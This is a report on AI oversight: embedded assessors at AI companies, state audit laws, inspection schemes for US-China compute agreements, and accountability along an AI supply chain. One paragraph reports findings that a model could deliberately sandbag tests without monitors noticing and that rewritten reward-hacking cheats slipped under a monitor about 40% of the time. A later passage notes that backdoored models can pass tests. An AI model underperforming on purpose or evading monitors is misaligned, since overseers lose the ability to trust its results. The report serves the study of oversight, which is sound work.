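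Working alongside employees also creates personal ties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that assessors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who also runs a consultancy, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks assessors need access to people more than documents, because even a million files are useless without someone to explain them. Rotating the assessors would reduce the personal ties, but new assessors would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

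Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some findings secret. Apollo Research's paper on training runs distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as an improvement to an algorithm. A company can protect the first kind by keeping the analysis on its own computers and limiting how much data can leave. These controls don't protect the second kind, because an assessor can remember it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before assessors may join a competitor, similar to a one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners. An assessor under such a rule might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor at once.

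### Keeping pace with the companies

Companies constantly change their models, agents and monitoring, so a careful assessment can be out of date before the assessor publishes it. Assessment also takes many kinds of expertise. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations are qualified, and that embedded work may take those organisations' staff away from testing models before release.

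AI tools could do more of the reading, but the OpenAI investigation showed that this can be costly and unreliable. The models are also becoming harder to assess. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when told to, could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught by monitors built to detect this. At Anthropic, monitors reliably detected about 90% of known cases in which a model cheated to earn rewards in training. But when Anthropic had a model repeatedly rewrite detected cheats while reading the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard, but an assessor who checked only the 90% figure would still overestimate the monitors.

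### What US states require

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can narrow or end them when the agreements expire. Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). According to Charnock and colleagues, the auditor checks whether the company complied with the part of the law that requires a published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework might pass. Companies also hire their own auditors, which leaves much of the independence problem unsolved.

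California and New York rely on disclosure instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, reports that it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Both states depend mainly on companies' own reports, so a monitoring gap that a company has not noticed could remain unknown to the state until it causes an incident.

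## Checking AI agreements between rival states

Illinois can order an AI company to hire an auditor, and New York can fine one that fails to report a serious incident. China and the United States have no such power over each other. If they agreed to limit the training of very large models, they would have to let each other check their data centres or rely on each other's word.

A government can cheat in ways that a cloud company can't. It can pressure its chipmakers, threaten employees who might talk, and practise attacking copies of the inspection equipment until it succeeds. The other state's inspectors, in turn, might steal model weights or learn about military projects. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a design for such inspections, argues that rival states will never both trust the same complex chip. It mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering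 only its dopants, the trace chemicals that control how it conducts electricity. The layout stayed the same, so the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A state that suspects its rival of tampering with a chip therefore has little reason to trust the chip's attestation.

Inspectors have an advantage because a state that wants the agreement to continue has to cheat in secret, and a single detected violation can expose it. Inspection can therefore deter cheating without making it impossible, as in an optimistic scheme. But a nuclear power has no deposit to forfeit, so the consequences of being caught depend on what the other side is willing to do.

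### What inspectors have to find out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would have to check the computing a state declares and make sure it hasn't left any out.

Undeclared computing could happen in a secret data centre or in spare hours at a known one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends finding secret sites by tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave and check that they arrive at declared sites. Cameras could then show whether anyone moves them. Inspectors might also be able to check roughly where future chips are by timing their replies to messages. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond,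 so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometres from the sender. But if someone extracted the chip's secret key, another device could answer in its place.

At a known data centre, inspectors can add up the declared work and calculate how much chip time is unaccounted for. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for all but 5%. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 5 × 10^23 undeclared operations could fit in the remaining time. The EU's AI Act, as Ansari notes, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A treaty with the same limit could allow this gap, which is about a twentieth of the limit. Across a million chips for a year, however, a 5% gap would be enough for about 60 training runs at the limit.

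A safety evaluation needs its own check, because the host could test a cautious model and deploy a different one. Inspectors could hash the weights during the test and look for the same hash in random samples of the deployed model's use. A match would show that the host tested the model it deployed.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

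| Layer | What inspectors observe | Who controls the equipment | What stays secret | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records the chips keep of their own work | The host, though the chips may come from an untrusted supplier | Models, data and code, if both sides can secure the analysis | Some features are common, but states could probably get around them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Both sides vet the devices | The same | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
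| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar signals | Both sides vet the sensors and a small computing cluster | The same | Needs research and new equipment |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | No special equipment | Anything outside a narrow list of subjects | Could start fairly soon |
| Interviews | Answers from staff, and contradictions between them | No special equipment | Anything the agreed questions leave out | Could start fairly soon |
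| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and data from hacking | The spying state | Only what the host manages to hide | States already do this |

Security features in the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but states might have to replace their current chips. They could add some taps and sensors to existing data centres. A tap gives fairly direct evidence of what the chips are computing, while a power meter shows only how heavily they are being used. Inspectors using power meters would also have to rerun some of the declared work on a trusted cluster and estimate how much power all the declared work should have used.

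Whether staff report a violation depends on how many of them know about it and how loyal they are. If 200 employees know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 employees, it is 18%. A government that chose loyal staff and threatened their families could make both figures much lower. Intelligence agencies don't need the host's cooperation, but other countries can't easily check what they report.

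Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. If six independent layers each missed 30% of violations, fewer than one violation in 1,000 would escape all six. That estimate seems too optimistic because the layers share weaknesses. Taps and sensors reveal nothing about a building that inspectors don't know exists, and both may need a trusted cluster to analyse their data. A secret site with a small, loyal staff could defeat most of the layers at once.

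### Physical access or new hardware

Scher and Thiergart put more emphasis on physical access. They argue that inspectors in the building can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, if the host let them in. Most of the other methods would take years to develop.

One possible exception is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the chip's memory contents with the work the host declared. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

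Another proposal is to limit how fast data can leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but a slow one to the outside. If the group generates 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it needs to send only 400 kilobytes a second. Training a model with 100 billion parameters together with other groups might require sending 200 gigabytes at every step, which would take almost six days at that speed. Compressing the data a hundredfold would cut this to about 80 minutes, still too slow for most training. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so the limit might need to tighten over time.

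*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could check data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes requires special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* aims to make checks possible within weeks or months, mostly with equipment already on the market. Its target is an added cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, which would be $400 million for a data centre with $40 billion of hardware. Nobody has built such a system, so these targets are weak evidence of what one would cost.

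### One inspection, step by step

The same design appears in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). An inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The host arranges its AI chips so that all data entering or leaving a group passes through a monitored cable.
2. A simple device on the cable hashes everything that passes. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, which commit the host to its records. The host stores the data and keeps a log of what each part was for.
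3. The two sides select random segments of the record.
4. The host sends the data for those segments to a sealed computer room in its own data centre. Computers there check the data against the hashes and rerun the work.
5. Only a pass or fail for each segment leaves the room.

In the working draft, the inspecting state picks the segments. The host might prefer a joint draw, since a rival choosing freely could look for interesting projects. Suppose there are 10,000 segments. Each side commits to a secret number and then reveals it. If the numbers are 7,312 and 4,905, their sum is 12,217, and its last four digits select segment 2,217. If either side chooses its number at random, the other can't steer the result.

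Each side brings its own computer and both process the same data, so the two sides don't have to trust the same machine. If the host's computer falsely reports a pass, the inspecting state's computer will give a different result. If the inspecting state tries to use its computer to send out stolen weights, that computer's output won't match the host's. Both sides need to examine only simple optical parts, such as splitters that copy a signal and links that carry it in one direction.

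A malicious device could still hide information in the timing or colour of its light. The host therefore receives each outgoing message and resends it with its own laser. The inspecting state gets a copy of the new signal to confirm that the host hasn't changed the message.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complex to trust. Each side can run the heavy computation on such chips without giving them the result the host reported. A tampered chip then can't repeat the expected answer, as IBM's endorsers could. The host also has to log details such as batch sizes, so that a correct rerun gives exactly the same result.

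The chance of detection is calculated as it was for a random sample of malaria runs. If each segment has a 1% chance of selection and a banned training run is spread over 300 segments, inspectors have a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of catching it. If the run fits into 30 segments, the chance falls to 26%.

The 95% figure also assumes that a rerun always exposes a banned segment. If the software recognised only half of the banned segments, the chance of detection would fall to 78%. Rerunning 1% of the work at a site with 200,000 chips would keep about 2,000 equally fast chips busy on each side, which alone would exceed the draft's ideal budget. For a run spread over 3,000 segments, inspectors could check one segment in 1,000 and still have a 95% chance.

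A failed check doesn't prove cheating, because a hardware fault or a bug in the inspection software could also cause it. If one honest segment in 10,000 failed and inspectors checked 10,000 a day, they would have about one false alarm a day. The draft warns that treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing them would give cheats an excuse. It proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on how to investigate, with the host disclosing more at each stage. They also need a limit on faults, since a tampered computer could leak a secret one bit at a time by causing faults on purpose.

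*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to measure how much data a host could hide. Inspectors rerun permitted work and check how well the rerun predicts the data that left the building. If the host could choose freely between two plausible words at every step, it could hide one bit in each word. A billion words a day would then carry 125 megabytes of results from a secret project. If the rerun left such a choice at only one word in 1,000, the host could hide 125 kilobytes a day.

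This kind of inspection is easiest for chips that answer users' requests, because these chips can work in groups of a few hundred. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so inspectors might have to treat the whole cluster as one group or develop taps for much faster connections. Training is therefore harder to inspect, which is a drawback for a treaty whose main purpose is to limit it.

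### Ways around the inspectors

The most serious objection is that a state could do its banned work in a hidden data centre. The working draft's design doesn't cover this possibility, which the draft calls a very important problem that will need a political solution. A hidden site wouldn't need to be enormous. At the speed assumed above, 5,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 58 days. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several clusters of this size could train one model together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

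Monitoring also reduces the host's performance somewhat. To check that chips aren't secretly holding another model, inspectors could fill the chips' memory with random data and ask for samples of it. The draft estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group's main memory and hours for its storage drives. A 30-minute check every day would use 2% of the group's time. A state might accept this loss if its rival lost as much, but not if it suspected the rival of having unmonitored chips.

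Even perfect records of training might not reveal what makes a model dangerous. Ansari points out that a company can get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24, well below a limit of 10^25, if the model uses enough extra computing when it runs. Inspectors could also monitor how states use their models, but they would need access to far more commercial and military activity. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule addresses the danger.

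### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never settled on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal.

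An AI treaty could also start with whatever is easiest to check, but much less is visible from outside. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power supply, but the building looks the same whether its chips are training a banned model or processing customers' requests. A state can also copy a model's weights in minutes, whereas it can't copy uranium.

Experience in nuclear arms control is also discouraging about shared equipment. According to the working draft, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The treatment of refusals may be a more useful precedent. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume that a country which refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules. An AI treaty could allow the same presumption, so that a host couldn't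 avoid a bad result by refusing inspection.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear verification to argue that technical work should begin even if a political opening seems unlikely. It also proposes an expert exchange on verification. Some of this is already happening. In November, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the US and China.

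### Talks in late 2026

The United States and China are still a long way from inspecting each other. In September, after Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump at the White House, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither passage mentions inspections. The passages are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

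On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help each side design better tests, but neither would have to show that it had used them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

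Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work. The agreement would be especially hard to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that detailed checks on AI in weapons face severe political obstacles. A government could also change a weapon's software soon after inspectors left. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a similar statement about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but it was not a formal agreement, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

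The rivalry over chips complicates any deal. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in other countries. Such controls might help inspectors by keeping AI computing in fewer countries. But Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy while it tries to develop its own. The more it succeeds, the more inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count chips.

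In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept limits that keep it permanently in second place, and that to get a deal, the United States must be ready to threaten to slow China's progress. Better inspection can't settle the two countries' disagreement over what the limits should be.

A wider treaty looks even less likely while the United States opposes global regulation. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), it is possible now, or will be soon, to verify how much computing a developer uses, roughly where that computing takes place and whether the developer follows safety procedures. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025, is a forum for discussing civilian AI and has no power to inspect anyone. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

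## Assigning responsibility when each party sees only a part

A hospital that buys an AI tool may not know every company whose work goes into it. Suppose the tool reads chest X-rays and tells radiologists which patients to look at first. A small vendor wrote the software, which sends each X-ray to a second company's general-purpose model, and a third company runs that model in its cloud. If the tool puts a patient with a collapsed lung at the back of the queue, the hospital and the three companies may each honestly believe that another made the mistake.

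In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. One solution is to make each of them answer for their own part. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisations that rely on algorithms, builds on Maranke Wieringa's idea of a "networked account", in which several actors must explain and justify what they did. They can do so only if they know enough about their part. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, calls each company's limited view its "accountability horizon" and notes that some companies don't know the whole chain they belong to.

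### What each party can see

In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor rents the model through the cloud company and has no contract with the company that trained it. The table shows roughly what each party could see under that arrangement. It draws partly on the *Model Documentation Form* from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The form separates information meant for authorities from information for companies that build on a model.

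| Information | Hospital | Vendor | Model company | Cloud company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays and later diagnoses | Yes | What the hospital shares | No | X-rays pass through its machines | On request |
| Vendor's code and its instructions to the model | No | Yes | No | Instructions pass through its machines | On request |
| How the model company trained the model | No | Types and sources of data, and how the company processed it | Yes | Probably the same as the vendor | A fuller description, on request |
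| Which version of the model answered | No | Only the advertised name | Only what it supplied | Yes | On request, if a record exists |
| Logs of the model's service | No | Usually not | Perhaps some | Yes | On request |

The regulator can see a lot in principle, but only if it knows what to ask for. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, a national authority that wants a model's documentation has to go through the EU's AI Office. Even then, the evidence of the model's identity may be weak. The form suggests a hash for a model that people download, but for one that runs as a service it accepts a web address, which shows where the vendor sent the X-ray but doesn't identify the model that read it.

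There are some important claims that no party can verify. The vendor wants to confirm that the model wasn't trained on the X-rays in the vendor's accuracy test, but it can't see the training data, and the model company can't see the test. It is also hard for anyone to review all the instructions that shape an answer. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in such a chain can add hidden instructions to the model but can see only its own. All these instructions pass through the cloud company's machines, but its staff may not have permission to read them.

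Nobody knows how many patients the tool wrongly clears. If 20 cleared patients have lung cancer, and 12 return to the same hospital while eight go elsewhere, that hospital will count at most 12 mistakes. Several hospitals could use divided computation to count such patients without pooling their records, and attested hardware could compare the vendor's test with the training data. But the vendor can't force a company to take part if it has no contract with that company.

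Outsiders may struggle even to list the companies involved. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The map was built outward from 36 large model developers, so it is most complete around them. It omits private deals. A regulator could use it to find a supplier that many hospitals depend on, but could easily miss a small vendor.

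### What provenance records prove

A provenance record shows where data, code or a model came from and who changed it. *Sentry* (2025) describes model signing, in which the publisher signs a hash of the model's files and a public log records the signature. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), neither such a signature nor a standard record of how the software was built shows which website distributed the files.

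A component list names the models, datasets and software inside a product. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. The hospital could use these labels to decide which of the vendor's claims to question.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains a model, hashes the datasets and the finished model, and signs a list of the hashes. But it allows only a fixed training procedure, with no custom scripts, so it would not suit a company developing a new kind of model. *Atlas* (2025) tries to combine component lists, build records and public logs into one history of a model.

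All these records could be accurate for a model that misreads X-rays. A dataset's hash doesn't show whether its labels are correct. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites research in which a model with a backdoor passed standard tests. An attacker could sign that model as easily as a model without a backdoor.

The chain of signatures often breaks when someone compresses a model. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed language models on Hugging Face. The original developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed copy, which usually comes from someone else. That person can sign the copy, but their signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original. To check that, an outsider has to repeat the compression and get the same bits, but none of the 198 repositories recorded enough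 about the software environment to do this reliably.

The missing details can be small. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files in four repositories from the published information alone. They then specified whether the program combines multiplication and addition into one step and, for some models, how much to compress each part. With these details, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor. The setting for multiplication and addition also caused the climate model MPAS-A to fail its consistency test on a new supercomputer. Recording this setting would take almost no effort, but an exact match would show only that the compression was done honestly, since a backdoor in the original would also be in the copy.

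### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act would normally treat the X-ray tool as high-risk, because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. The vendor is the "provider" and has most of the duties, including managing risks and showing that the tool is accurate. Under *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk), the vendor must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, access and help they will give. This rule covers general-purpose models even if they are open source, but exempts other free and open-source components.

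The hospital is the "deployer". AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the hospital to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, monitor how the tool works, and keep the logs the hospital controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff use it correctly, the hospital must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities.

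A hospital can also take on the provider's duties, for instance by using a general chatbot to read X-rays. The chatbot's maker must then share technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But the maker can avoid this by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The hospital would then have to meet the provider's duties without the maker's information about the chatbot.

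The Act refers to agreements between the provider and each supplier, but Schnurr points out that the vendor may not know who all its suppliers are. Schnurr recommends passing information along existing contracts instead, from the model company to the cloud company and then to the vendor. This is more practical, but information can get lost. If each company passes on 80% of the warnings it should, the vendor receives 64% of the model company's warnings and the hospital receives 51%.

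Schnurr also recommends that suppliers owe this help only to providers with whom they have a direct contract about the high-risk system. Under this rule, the model company would owe the vendor nothing. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com were among the companies that gave support or input to the series that includes Schnurr's paper. They are not responsible for its conclusions, but large suppliers would probably welcome this recommendation. The Act also does not separately require suppliers to help investigate a serious incident, so the vendor would depend on its contracts for that help too.

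The duties of providers and deployers were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the later group, so until August 2028 the hospital has to rely mainly on medical device law and its contract with the vendor.

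A tool already on the market by the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The vendor's software might stay the same for years while the model behind it changes every few months. If authorities looked only at the software, the tool could remain exempt even though a different model was reading the X-rays.

### When every part passes

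Suppose the vendor's software asks the model to describe each X-ray and add a final line if the case is urgent. In the vendor's tests, no answer was longer than 450 tokens. The cloud company cuts off answers at 500 tokens to control costs. The model company then releases an update that finds more disease but writes longer explanations. Some answers now reach 600 tokens, so the hospital never receives their last line. The vendor's software treats any case without that line as routine.

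An assessor would find that the new model is more accurate than the old one. The cloud company ran the right model and applied its published limit, the vendor's code is the approved version, and the hospital followed its instructions. A cryptographic proof might not expose the problem either, since FlashProve accepts a reply the provider has cut short. Patients with several medical problems are likely to get the longest answers, so the tool would fail some of the people who most need a doctor.

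Each check depends on an assumption about another part of the system. The vendor assumes that answers are short, and the cloud company assumes that nothing important comes after 500 tokens. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns of risks that arise only when different companies' technologies interact. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Here, the vendor could have prevented the harm most easily by treating a missing line as an error. The other two companies would share some of the blame if they knew that longer answers were being cut off and warned nobody.

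To prevent such failures, someone has to test the whole tool after each change. If the cut-off removes the last line in 5% of urgent cases, a test on 100 urgent X-rays has a 99.4% chance of revealing it. But the vendor has to know that the model has changed. Schnurr suggests that suppliers notify vendors of such changes without waiting for a request, which means keeping in touch with every company that uses their products in a high-risk system.

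Better records would help only if they covered the connections between the parts. *Accountability Capture* (2025) examines how record-keeping rules change oversight itself, including through an organisation's choice of which interactions to record. If each company logs only its own work, an investigator could receive four sets of records, none showing an obvious fault.

### Combining the verdicts of three checkers

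Suppose three independent checkers test the whole X-ray tool after each update. Each catches 90% of faulty updates and raises a false alarm about 5% of sound ones. The results depend on how many alarms it takes to stop an update:

| Rule | Faulty updates caught | Sound updates stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% |
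| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

All three miss a fault with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, so acting on any alarm catches 99.9%. All three correctly pass a sound update with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so at least one raises a false alarm 14.3% of the time. For the rule that requires two alarms, the chance of catching a fault is

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

and the chance of stopping a sound update is

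3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

If ten of 1,000 updates are faulty, acting on any alarm catches 9.99 of them on average but also stops 141 sound updates. Requiring two alarms catches 9.72 and stops about seven sound updates. Acting on any alarm produces about 500 extra false alarms for each extra fault it catches. This trade-off may be worthwhile if a false alarm takes an hour of a radiologist's time, but not if it takes the tool out of use for a week. A hospital could use both rules, investigating after one alarm and stopping the update after two.

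Shared blind spots weaken both rules. Suppose all three checkers use X-rays from the same public collection, which makes 5% of faults invisible to them. Each still catches 90% of all faults, and they are independent on the faults they can see. Acting on any alarm then catches 95.0% of faults, and requiring two alarms catches 94.2%. Under the first rule, the share of faults that escape rises from one in 1,000 to one in 20. Adding more checkers who use the same X-rays can't bring that share below 5%. If the checkers also react to the same harmless oddities, requiring two alarms will stop more sound updates than the table shows.

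Requiring two alarms works very badly if the checkers specialise. Suppose one examines the model, another the cloud service and another the vendor's software, and only one of them can see a particular fault. That checker catches it 90% of the time, but the group acts only if another checker raises a false alarm at the same time. The group would therefore stop the faulty update only about 9% of the time. When checkers specialise, one well-founded alarm should be enough to stop an update.

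### Governing the checkers

If a vendor decides who may join the group of checkers, it might choose lenient members, and if existing members decide, they might exclude their competitors. To address this, the EU lets public authorities decide. Only bodies they have designated can carry out the outside assessments that the AI Act requires, and only for the types of AI their designation covers. This approach can cause delays. Under the 2026 amendment, bodies that already assess medical devices can assess high-risk AI in those devices for 18 months without a new designation. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties for medical devices begin. If few bodies have a new designation by then, vendors may face a long wait.

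Checkers may also collude. Suppose a group of ten hospitals picks three members at random to check each update, and the vendor has secretly won over three of the ten. If it takes two alarms to stop an update, the vendor's allies can protect a faulty one when they hold at least two of the three places, which happens about 18% of the time. If one alarm is enough, they need all three places, and the chance falls to 0.8%. But that rule also lets a single rival of the vendor block a sound update. Random selection makes collusion harder to plan, and sealed verdicts prevent members from copying one another. Neither helps much in a small field where the same few experts meet regularly.

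Some members may be much less able than others to rerun a model. Bore and colleagues describe disease modelling as a fragmented field in which researchers often lack the computing resources to use other people's models. A rural hospital without those resources might approve whatever a large teaching hospital found, so two votes would rest on one test. The group could buy shared computing time, with larger members paying more. But if it bought that time from the company that runs the X-ray tool's model, that company would be supplying the evidence about its own service. Who provides the equipment matters as well as who pays, as it does with outside assessors at AI companies.

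A patient injured by a dangerous tool that the checkers approved will want to know whom to sue. The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), both the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component can be liable, and whoever compensates the patient can try to recover money from the other liable parties. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of products that people use together. The patient might therefore win a case over the missing line without proving which company was most to blame.

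That summary does not list independent checkers among those liable. Lawmakers could make them pay for careless approvals and require them to carry insurance. This would give checkers a reason to be thorough, but it could drive out small organisations or encourage checkers to approve only narrow claims about single parts. Old cases would be difficult whoever was liable, because patients can have up to 25 years to claim for an injury that emerges slowly, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A patient with a missed tumour might sue long after the hospital had deleted its logs. Hospitals would therefore need to keep them for much longer, which creates a privacy risk.

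The power to halt the tool is also divided. The hospital can stop using it at once but sees little of how it works. The model company might learn of a fault first, from other customers, but withdrawing the model could disrupt many hospitals. The AI Office can withdraw some systems from the market, mainly those whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. Here, the vendor and the model company are separate, so a national authority would normally decide, and it would have to ask the AI Office for the model's documentation.

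One remedy is to let any checker pause the tool for a day or two, and to require a majority to extend the pause. This limits the damage a rival or a false alarm can do. Railway signals can safely turn red when two programs disagree, but a hospital that pauses its tool still has patients waiting. If it has come to rely on the tool and has too few radiologists to read every X-ray promptly, a pause could delay diagnoses, including urgent ones. The hospital would need to keep enough trained staff to work without the tool, which would use up some of the money it hoped to save by buying it.
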